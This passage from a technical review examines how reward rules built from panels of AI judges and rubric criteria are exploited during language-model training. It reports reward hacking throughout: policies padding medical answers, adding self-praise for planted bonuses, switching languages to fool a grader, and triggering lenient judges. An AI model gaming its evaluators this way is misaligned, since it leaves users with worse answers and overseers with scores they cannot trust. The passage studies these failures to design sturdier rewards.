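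The proof first shows that the loss in quality is at most a constant times the typical distance between the averaged reward and the true one. It then calculates that distance with the same sum of variances and covariances as before. This step assumes that the reward models are independent draws, such as separate training runs, and that their expected score for every response equals its true reward. Under these assumptions, the covariances are zero and the mean squared error is σ²/n.

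The optimism comes from the second assumption. Suppose every training run learns to add a bonus, h, to long answers. The runs may still be independent, in that their random deviations are unrelated, but their scores now centre on the true reward plus h. The mean squared error becomes the average of h², plus σ²/n. Adding reward models shrinks only the second term, so with enough of them the bonus is the only error left, and the policy approaches one trained to write long answers.

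Training panel members separately is not enough if they all learn the same bias from the same data, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave systematic bias to future work.

The guarantee also depends on the constant in the first step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the drift penalty has weight λ, the constant in the proof can be as large as e^(2/λ)/λ, which is about 7 when λ is 1 and 109 when λ is 0.5. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further toward overrated responses, so the guarantee quickly becomes less useful, much as the limit for best-of-K rises with K.

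### Unanimity still lets shared errors through

Requiring every judge to accept works well against errors made by individual judges, but it doesn't catch an error they all share, because no judge objects. A robust average doesn't correct such an error either, because it works by discounting outliers and a shared error produces none.

Suppose 5% of bad answers contain a flaw that fools every judge, and each judge independently accepts 10% of the other bad answers. If a panel must be unanimous to accept an answer, three judges accept 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ = 5.1% of bad answers, and nine accept 5.0%. Adding judges nearly eliminates the independent errors, but it can't bring the rate below 5%.

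Search makes this much worse. If the policy draws 32 bad answers independently, there is an 81% chance that at least one gets past all three judges, compared with 3% without the shared flaw. Training has a similar effect, because it reinforces the answers that pass, and under unanimity nearly all the bad answers that pass have the shared flaw. A strict rule can therefore steer a policy toward the errors the panel is least able to detect.

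### What an outside check has to do

To find a shared error, a developer needs information from outside the panel. The cleanest source is an *exact verifier*, which might compare a final answer with the known solution or run a program against tests. But many tasks have no such check, and a verifier covers only what it tests, so it can pass a correct final number reached by faulty reasoning. Tests can also be too hard to be informative. On a coding benchmark, one of Afrin and Shihab's generators wrote no programs that passed, so the results couldn't distinguish better programs from worse ones.

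Another AI judge from outside the panel could serve as a substitute, but it may share the panel's errors. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of the panel. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, answers that one model scored higher tended to score lower with the other, so at least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality there.

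An outside judge distorts the measurement of the panel's shared error even when its own errors are unrelated to the panel's. If the judge underrates a response by 2 points, every panel member appears to overrate that response by an extra 2, which looks exactly like an error the panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that a second outside check can remove this distortion if the two checks' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. They suggest pairing checks that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models.

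For essays or medical advice, the most practical check may be to have people label responses without seeing the panel's verdicts. People share errors too, though perhaps fewer. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three sentence tasks, about twice as many as the AI panels. This comparison favours people, because the answers counted as correct were the majority views of those same annotators.

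A useful check sometimes requires only a few labels. At the 9.1% error rate in Kohli's unanimous verdicts, a reviewer who checked 32 of them at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer would need to check about 300 for the same chance. Proving that a panel is safe under search takes much more data. Afrin and Shihab derived a formal guarantee that uses two outside checks, but with 80 problems it was too loose to rule anything out, and they estimate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs of responses.

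The sample should include responses that every judge accepted, not just those with close votes. It should also come from the current policy. Training selects for responses that the panel approves, so a panel that made few shared mistakes on earlier responses may make many on newer ones.

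## What happens when the votes are the criteria of a rubric?

A rubric is like a large panel in which each voter judges one criterion. Under a weighted sum, a policy can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones, such as the reminder to stay hydrated mentioned earlier. In experiments from 2026, medical policies trained this way met more criteria, but their answers became less suitable for the people asking. Researchers disagree about how much of the damage comes from the weighted sum and how much from lenient judges or missing criteria.

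### Equal pay for unequal effort

Suppose a rubric has m criteria. Criterion i has weight wᵢ, and the judge's verdict sᵢ is 1 if the response fits the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The usual reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights.

When the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, meeting a criterion adds its weight to the reward, however hard it is to meet. Suppose there are ten criteria, each with a weight of 0.1. One asks for the right decision about urgency, and some amount of training could raise the policy's success rate on it from 40% to 45%. Another asks for a reminder to rest, and the same amount of training could raise that rate from 10% to 90%. The first change adds 0.005 to the expected reward, and the second adds 0.08, or 16 times as much. *Scoring Higher,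 Answering Worse* makes this argument for medical rubrics, but notes that it concerns the objective and doesn't prove what training will do.

Under GRPO, a criterion also affects training only if some responses in a group meet it and others don't. *RuACT* (2026) counted how often this condition failed while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics. In 25% of cases no response in the group met the criterion, and in 36% all of them did. So the hardest criteria may have no influence, whatever their weight, and the easiest stop having any influence once the policy always meets them.

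Two other experiments suggest that a policy trained on a plain sum makes too little progress on hard criteria. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, told the policy during early training which heavily weighted criteria it kept missing, and reinforced the better answers that resulted. This raised the average over eight benchmarks by 1.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for a 14-billion one, compared with training on the sum alone. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replaced the sum with a method from educational testing. It estimates each criterion's difficulty, then finds the overall quality that best explains a response's pattern of passes and fails. The trained policy met 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average than one trained on the sum, and 2.8 to 5.6 points more of the hard and very hard ones in medicine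 and science. However, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues trained each version only once.

Equal weights don't even guarantee that each criterion adds equally to the reward if the judge gives graded scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If the gain is 20 for one criterion and 5 for another, meeting the first adds four times as much to an unweighted sum. Rescaling the scores to equalize the gains made the rankings less accurate. On one dataset, the share of groups in which the reward ranked every response correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling magnified the noise in criteria with small gains.

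### More criteria met, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains the most detailed test of the plain sum. Its researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO for 300 steps. The medical prompts came with rubrics of roughly 20 to 30 criteria, and a small Doubao model was the judge. They trained each version three times from different random seeds.

A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the policies on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each question, which published work usually reports. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising clinicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. One of these criteria is that the response states an emergency referral clearly rather than burying it in text.

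Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller runs and saved the policy every 50 steps, they found that the decline came early, with appropriateness dropping from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

Answers had also become about four times as long. One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both clinicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid a referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

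The decline doesn't depend on scoring by criteria. The researchers also showed pairs of medical answers to two judges who had no rubric. With ties left out, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna, from another model family, preferred it in 94%.

### Testing the reward before training

A developer can look for this problem before training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that imitate what trained policies do, and recorded how the reward changed. They tested the plain sum, the same criteria in groups where all must be met, and their own method, ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria. The table gives the average change in reward, where the full reward is 100.

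| Edit to the answer | Plain sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase shows that score changes of about one point mean little. Under the plain sum, then, an answer loses no meaningful score by recommending an unnecessary and risky test or by leaving out its most important advice. Mentioning a relevant item without saying anything useful about it raises the score by 7.3 points. Grouping removes that gain, but even ProRubric barely penalizes an answer for losing its key advice.

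The edit test also shows that grouping doesn't remove the incentive to add material nobody asked for. When the researchers added relevant extra material to the end of answers to 35 medical prompts, the reward rose by 41.4 points under the plain sum and by 48.8 under ProRubric.

### How grouping changes the incentive

ProRubric uses a language model to sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it sorted 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the tests to expect, and communicating clearly. Each group has the combined weight of its criteria, and the judge returns one verdict on the whole group.

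Within a group, the return works as it does under unanimity. If the criteria hold independently, the return on one criterion is the group's share of the total weight multiplied by the policy's probability of meeting each of the other criteria in the group.

Suppose a group carries half of the total weight and has three equally weighted criteria, which the policy meets with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The plain sum gives each criterion a return of 0.17. Grouping lowers the return on the two easy criteria to 0.08 and 0.09 and raises the return on the hard one to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. But if the policy met the two easy criteria only 10% of the time, the return on the hard one would be 0.005. Grouping therefore gives the policy a strong incentive to meet the last missing criterion in a nearly complete group, but little incentive to start on a group it mostly fails.

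Grouping can only enforce what the criteria mention, and none of them forbade a needless test. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a *failure clause*, a condition under which the group fails no matter how good the rest of the answer is. In the car accident example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. A penalty in a weighted sum is weaker, because a policy can offset it by meeting more of the other criteria.

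The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on several versions of the reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Plain sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Plain sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
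| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, about a third of what the plain sum had lost. Even the worst of the three grouped runs, at 31.9, beat the best run with the plain sum, at 28.4. Shorter answers scored hardly better, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. New weights didn't help either, although they tripled the value of critical criteria, gave no credit for formatting or duplicates, and penalized needless tests. Even a critical criterion with triple weight adds only a fixed number of points, so an answer that fails it can make up the loss by meeting enough easy criteria.

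The table gives much less support to strictness. ProRubric with partial credit, where the judge rates each group from 0 to 3, did as well as all-or-nothing verdicts. So did having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. In all three versions, the judge considers related criteria together and no criterion earns a separate reward. The formula for the return also predicts that training will first complete the groups that lack only one criterion. This happened, but it also happened under the plain sum, so it isn't evidence that grouping works through the incentive in the formula.

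Using a single group left about two thirds of the GRPO groups with identical rewards within each group and therefore no training signal, which probably explains the lower coverage.

### Where the remedy stops

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, as one would expect from a reward that gives so much credit for extra material. The policy can also still sacrifice score in one group to gain it in another.

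A penalty for drifting from the starting model raised appropriateness under both rewards, but the plain sum needed a stronger penalty to reach a similar level. With a penalty weight of 0.01, ProRubric reached an appropriateness of 48.0 and kept nearly half of its gain in coverage, while the plain sum reached only 27.9. With a weight of 0.04, the plain sum rose to 49.3 and ProRubric to 53.6, almost the untrained model's level, but coverage under both was only 1.8 points above its starting level.

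The medical material itself doesn't seem harmful. When the researchers trained the model to imitate responses, each the best of six by rubric score, appropriateness rose to 66.3.

Results also differed between domains. To compare four domains, the researchers scored answers in each on the same four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and leaving out material that doesn't help. The table gives the change from the untrained model.

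| Domain | Plain sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved even under the plain sum, and the researchers don't know why. In science, a policy can't meet a criterion such as deriving a particular energy just by mentioning the term, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Appropriateness fell anyway, because the policy was still rewarded for unrequested detail. Grouping the criteria as originally worded helped little there, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost. On a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, ProRubric scored slightly below the plain sum.

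All of these scores come from AI judges. On HealthBench's test of agreement with physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, close to the 0.65 that physicians average with one another. It did worst on criteria about how complex a response should be, scoring 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57, and this weakness matters because the study is about overlong answers. GPT-5.6-luna also ranked the untrained model best and the plain sum worst, but it rated the grouped original criteria above ProRubric. When the two judges compared answers without a rubric, they disagreed about whether ProRubric's policy was better than the untrained model. The evidence that the plain sum does harm in medicine is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

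### Credit without its prerequisite

Some criteria should count only if another criterion is met. An answer shouldn't earn credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false, and a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, point out that a weighted sum counts such criteria even when the ones they depend on aren't met. The total can therefore be wrong even when the judge is right about each criterion.

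Their method, GEAR, uses a language model to draw a map of which criteria depend on which. It then discounts a criterion's score when a prerequisite looks doubtful. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

where p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the score for the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for criteria that apply only under a certain condition. If an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.1 for getting the facts right, a strong prerequisite reduces the 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

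Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with the plain sum and with a hard rule that removes all credit when a prerequisite fails. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.9 on 500 HealthBench questions after training with GEAR, 56.7 with the plain sum and 54.6 with the hard rule. The three methods ranked in the same order on writing and legal benchmarks. When the model was trained with a map whose dependencies had been randomly rearranged, it scored 55.8, so the gain depended on having the right dependencies.

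The hard rule probably did badly because judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects a prerequisite, the answer also loses the credit for everything that depends on it. In 300 human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites really held, while the hard rule kept 23%. Judged by the judge's own scores, GEAR also cut the credit and penalties counted despite a failed prerequisite by 96.5% compared with the plain sum.

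Here a strict rule did worse than the plain sum, but strict grouping did better in the ProRubric experiments. The two rules differ in which criteria they link, and Lv and colleagues measured total rubric scores and held no clinicians' criteria out of training. Their results therefore don't show whether GEAR would prevent the fall in appropriateness. Both studies support judging related criteria in light of one another, but neither shows that all-or-nothing credit is better than partial credit.

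Some developers apply a strict rule only to the criteria that matter most. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response gets no reward at all if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. (Leaving out criteria at random during training is another option.)

### Lenient judges and missing criteria

A rival explanation for the decline in quality under rubric training doesn't involve adding up the scores for each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to judges that give credit too easily and rubrics that leave out much of what makes an answer good.

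To measure the first problem, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge now gave credit but hadn't at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three checkers reject:

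exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

A rate of 39% means that 39 of every 100 points of new credit went to criteria that none of the three checkers thought the answer had met. The true share of undeserved credit may be higher, because a criterion isn't counted if even one checker thought the answer had met it.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
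|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak judge had agreed with the checkers' majority on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. That difference looks small compared with what happened in training. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders and found that how often the errors occur matters less than whether the model being trained can learn to trigger them. In one study they cite, a model trained with 40% of questions graded backwards still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without grading errors. In another, a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy from 86% to below 1%.

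Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 36%, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a loosely related point. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for omitted content "vacuous credit" and explains that GRPO can then reinforce generic statements instead of the specific advice a criterion requires.

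Judges' tendency to accept partly met criteria can also undermine grouping. ProRubric relies on the judge to notice when one part of a long description is missing, so a lenient judge may allow some of the compensation that grouping was meant to prevent.

A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

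Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' content explains this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% was on criteria that rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. However, Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they trained each combination of judge and subject only once.

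### A judge with a planted bias

When a real judge has many biases, it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a testbed called CHERRL, in which they choose the bias. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge checks only for a planted feature, and the reward is the first judge's score plus 0.5 if the feature is present. The reward is therefore a weighted sum of two votes, the second of which is much easier to earn.

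They trained Qwen3-4B on health questions and on instruction following, each time with a bonus for one of four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. It did not learn to do so with blessings in instruction following or with the fixed format in health questions, perhaps because it rarely produced those features.

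The policy found some biases much sooner than others. To explain this, Wang and colleagues checked whether successful answers in the first 60 steps were more likely than unsuccessful ones to contain the feature. An odds ratio above 1 means they were.

| Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Blessings, health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words, health | 0.91 | 91 |
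| Certain words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format, instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise, health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

In both subjects, the policy took longer to find features that tended to accompany bad answers. This suggests that an easy-to-meet criterion is most dangerous when good answers also tend to meet it, since training then reinforces both together. Six runs are few, but the pattern held when the bonus was 0.3 or 1 instead of 0.5.

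How hard a feature was to produce also mattered. When asked directly, the untrained model produced the fixed format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format was the slowest to spread once the policy had discovered it. A planted bias could do considerable damage. Training on health questions raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

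### Is the sum to blame, or the judge and the rubric?

The two main studies are hard to compare because each kept fixed what the other changed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed how the criteria were combined but always trained with the same judge. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge but always used a weighted sum. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and in medicine the stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on the seven-point scale.

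The ProRubric experiments also give good evidence for the rival view. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the asker. With the plain sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. The new criterion closely resembles what the clinicians' criteria test, so part of the gain may come from training on nearly the same thing as the test measures. Still, the result shows that a missing criterion can matter about as much as the rule for combining verdicts.

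Judge leniency seems to have played a part there too. The plain sum raised coverage by 17.7 points when a judge from the same family as the training judge scored the policies, but by only 5.5 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them. On the clinicians' criteria, the related judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed in 28% of cases before training and about 45% afterwards.

These causes probably reinforce one another. A rubric with no criterion for relevance doesn't reward leaving material out, a lenient judge gives credit for material that is only roughly right, and summing the scores lets this credit outweigh a wrong decision. Grouping and the extra criterion together recovered about 60% of the lost appropriateness, so the judge and the credit that ProRubric still gives for added material may explain some of the rest. To separate the effects, researchers would have to train the same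 policy in all eight combinations of a weak or strong judge, a plain or grouped reward, and the extra criterion present or absent. None of these studies ran all eight.

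## Which rules resist targeting, and what do they cost?

Unanimity is the hardest rule to beat by capturing judges, but it rejects many good answers and often leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. A majority vote rejects few good answers but fails once the policy has captured most of the judges. The mean gives the richest training signal, but it lets high scores from some judges make up for a failing score from another. Picking a judge at random barely changes the policy's incentives. Since no rule corrects errors that all the judges share, developers also need judges that take no part in training.

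### How many captured judges a rule survives

Statisticians describe the robustness of an average by its *breakdown point*, the smallest share of the inputs that someone must corrupt to push the result arbitrarily far. For the mean of a large sample it is zero, because a single extreme enough number can move the mean anywhere. For the median it is one half, the highest value possible for an average of this kind, because if more than half of the inputs are corrupt, no one can tell from the numbers alone which group to believe.

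Judges usually score on a limited scale, so one captured judge can move the mean only so far. Suppose five judges give a bad answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 out of 10. The policy then captures them one at a time, starting with the strictest, and each captured judge gives a 10 instead.

| Captured judges | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4 | 3 |
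| 3 | 7.6 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 10 | 4 |

The mean rises with each captured judge. The median hardly changes until a third judge is captured, when it jumps to 10, so the median is better than the mean against two captured judges but worse against three.

A policy gains only by pushing the reward up, and when the reward is the minimum score, it must exploit all five judges to do that. The minimum is still as fragile as the mean by the statisticians' definition, since one judge can drag it down. This matters when a judge has the fault described earlier and rejects everything, because that judge alone can keep the reward low.

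### A robust average for faulty judges

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies this theory to panels of AI judges. It assumes that each judge usually gives a score centred on the truth but sometimes gives a corrupt one, which can take any value. In practice, a corrupt score can occur, for example, when software can't read a judge's reply and records a zero. This happened with the smallest judge on 33% of the samples in one dataset.

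Their method replaces the mean with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. If each judge gives one number, this is the ordinary median. The two differ when judges score several qualities at once. Suppose accuracy and clarity both deserve 2.5 out of 5, and a faulty judge gives them 0 and 5. Both numbers are within range, but the pair is far from the other judges' pairs. The method starts from the mean, then repeatedly recomputes it with less weight on judges whose scores are further from the current estimate, until the estimate settles.

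Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 judges on three datasets and corrupted up to half of them at random. On one dataset scored from 0 to 4, corruption that produced numbers far outside the scale gave the mean of three judges a typical error of 4,951, compared with 9.2 for the geometric median. A developer could prevent most of that error by discarding impossible scores. In a more realistic test, which set each quality's score to the top or bottom of the scale in 30% of cases, the error was about 1.45 for the mean and 1.18 for the geometric median. When the corrupt scores were all zeros, the two methods differed little. With no corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's.

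The guarantee can fail against a policy that looks for judges' errors. It covers the worst scores that corrupt judges could give, but it assumes that on average less than half of the panel is corrupt, and a policy can change that share. Suppose each of three judges independently fails on 10% of bad answers. At least two fail on only 2.8% of them, but if the policy samples 32 bad answers, there is a 60% chance that at least one answer fools at least two judges. When two judges are fooled, the geometric median moves toward their scores and away from the honest judge's.

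The guarantee is also weak for small panels. It holds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Nβ²/2), where N is the number of judges and β is a safety margin that must be below one half. With three judges, that bound is below 32%. A second version allows for correlated judges, but it guarantees nothing unless the panel is equivalent to more than four independent votes, and the three-judge panels in the experiments were equivalent to about 1.5. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is, but they support it only against accidental faults, because they included no policy that was trying to raise its score.

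### What strictness costs in good answers

Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 10% of good answers, independently of the others. Requiring unanimity then accepts 0.9³ = 72.9% of good answers with three judges and 0.9⁵ = 59.0% with five, while a majority vote accepts more as judges are added, going from 97.2% to 99.1%. If the judges always rejected the same good answers, both rules would accept 90%. Correlated errors therefore make unanimity reject fewer good answers, but they also weaken its resistance to targeting.

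Captured judges change the comparison. Suppose the three judges also wrongly accept 10% of bad answers each, and a captured judge accepts everything.

| Captured judges, out of 3 | Majority accepts (good / bad) | Unanimity accepts (good / bad) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% / 2.8% | 72.9% / 0.1% |
| 1 | 99% / 19% | 81% / 1% |
| 2 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 10% |

The gap between the two acceptance rates is *Youden's J*, a standard measure of a test's quality. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO with random grading errors. In their model, the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. A larger J generally means faster learning. Before any judge is captured, J is 0.94 for majority voting and 0.73 for unanimity, so majority voting gives the better training signal. With one captured judge, J is 0.80 under both rules. With two,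 it falls to zero under majority voting but stays at 0.80 under unanimity.

J weights both kinds of error equally, but wrong acceptances seem to do more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, the final score was 20.8 without errors. With a J of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

The difference can be much larger when a policy can learn to trigger the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic using graders with planted faults. One grader rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost every correct answer. The models still learned, a Qwen model by switching to Chinese and an OLMo model by repeating English words in a way that confused the language detector. But when graders wrongly accepted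 answers in ways the models could exploit, training stalled or collapsed.

This favours strict rules, as long as some correct answers still earn a reward. But accepting fewer wrong answers isn't always safer. Egashira and colleagues also tested a grader that accepted any number close enough to the right one, and progress stalled. When they narrowed the range to allow errors on only one side, the results were worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the model learned from the one-sided reward to overestimate or underestimate systematically. Unanimity likewise accepts only some of the bad answers that a majority would accept, and those could be the more harmful ones to learn from.

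### Unanimous juries on database queries

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) measured the trade-off with real judges. They asked 15 open models to write database queries for 82 requests, then had the best six judge one another's 492 queries. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases. They tested every possible panel of one to six judges, and a panel accepted a query only if all its members did.

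The best single judges had a J of just under 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three judges had only a slightly higher J. If three judges each accepted 60% of wrong queries independently, a panel that required unanimity would accept only 22%, so the small improvement suggests that the judges tended to accept the same wrong queries. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones.

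A panel's performance depended on which models were in it, as well as how many. Panels with the two strongest models tended to do best, and a panel that judged one model's queries well could judge another's poorly. A developer should therefore test a panel on the policy it will train.

The wrong-acceptance rates are probably based on few examples, because five of the six models answered almost every request correctly. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test majority voting or train a model against the panels, so their results show the drawbacks of using unanimity as a filter, but not whether it works better than majority voting as a training reward.

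### When every reward is the same

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses whose rewards are all equal. If each response independently passes with probability p, the probability that all G responses in a group pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With five judges that have the same 10% error rates, a policy that answers correctly 20% of the time, and groups of eight answers, a majority vote leaves 16% of groups without a signal and unanimity leaves 37%. On harder prompts, where only 2% of answers are correct, those shares rise to 80% and 91%. But some of the majority vote's extra signal on these prompts is wrong, because 30% of the answers it accepts are wrong, compared with under 0.1% for unanimity.

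Real tasks can be even less informative. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a pass-or-fail reward for finding the right document gave responses different rewards in only 6.5% of groups. A graded score helps because two failed responses can then earn different rewards. In *ARBOR* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for information, adding rubric scores created differences in 32% to 42% of the groups that had tied on the final result. But more signal doesn't always help, since in *Expert-Guided Rubrics* a richer reward based only on retrieval did no better than leaving the search queries unchanged.

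Lenient rules can lose their training signal too. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), all responses received the same reward in 24.5% of 32,653 groups, almost always because every response satisfied the whole rubric. A strict rule therefore tends to lose its signal early in training, while a lenient rule tends to lose it late.

The mean of several verdicts rarely produces ties, but GRPO can magnify a single judge's mistake, as it did the small bonus for negative answers described earlier. If one of five judges wrongly accepts one response in a group, and every other verdict is a rejection, that response gets the same normalized reward as if all five had accepted it. Under a majority vote, it would have gotten no reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this effect in a recommendation system trained on the choices of up to 40 people, where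 one person's vote could count as much as all 40. The paper calls this a worst case. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch, instead of a single group, avoids it.

### Does it help to pick a judge at random?

Gibbard showed that choosing one voter at random and following that voter's ballot is strategyproof. The same approach might seem to prevent targeting in training, because the policy can't predict which judge will score its response.

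Suppose one of n judges is chosen at random to score each response, with each judge equally likely. If the judges would give a response scores s₁ to sₙ, its expected reward is (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n, which is the mean. A trick that fools one judge out of five earns a fifth of the full reward every time under the mean, and the full reward a fifth of the time under the random rule. Training adds up rewards over many responses, so the incentive to use the trick is the same under both rules. The random rule needs only one judge per response, but it makes the rewards noisier.

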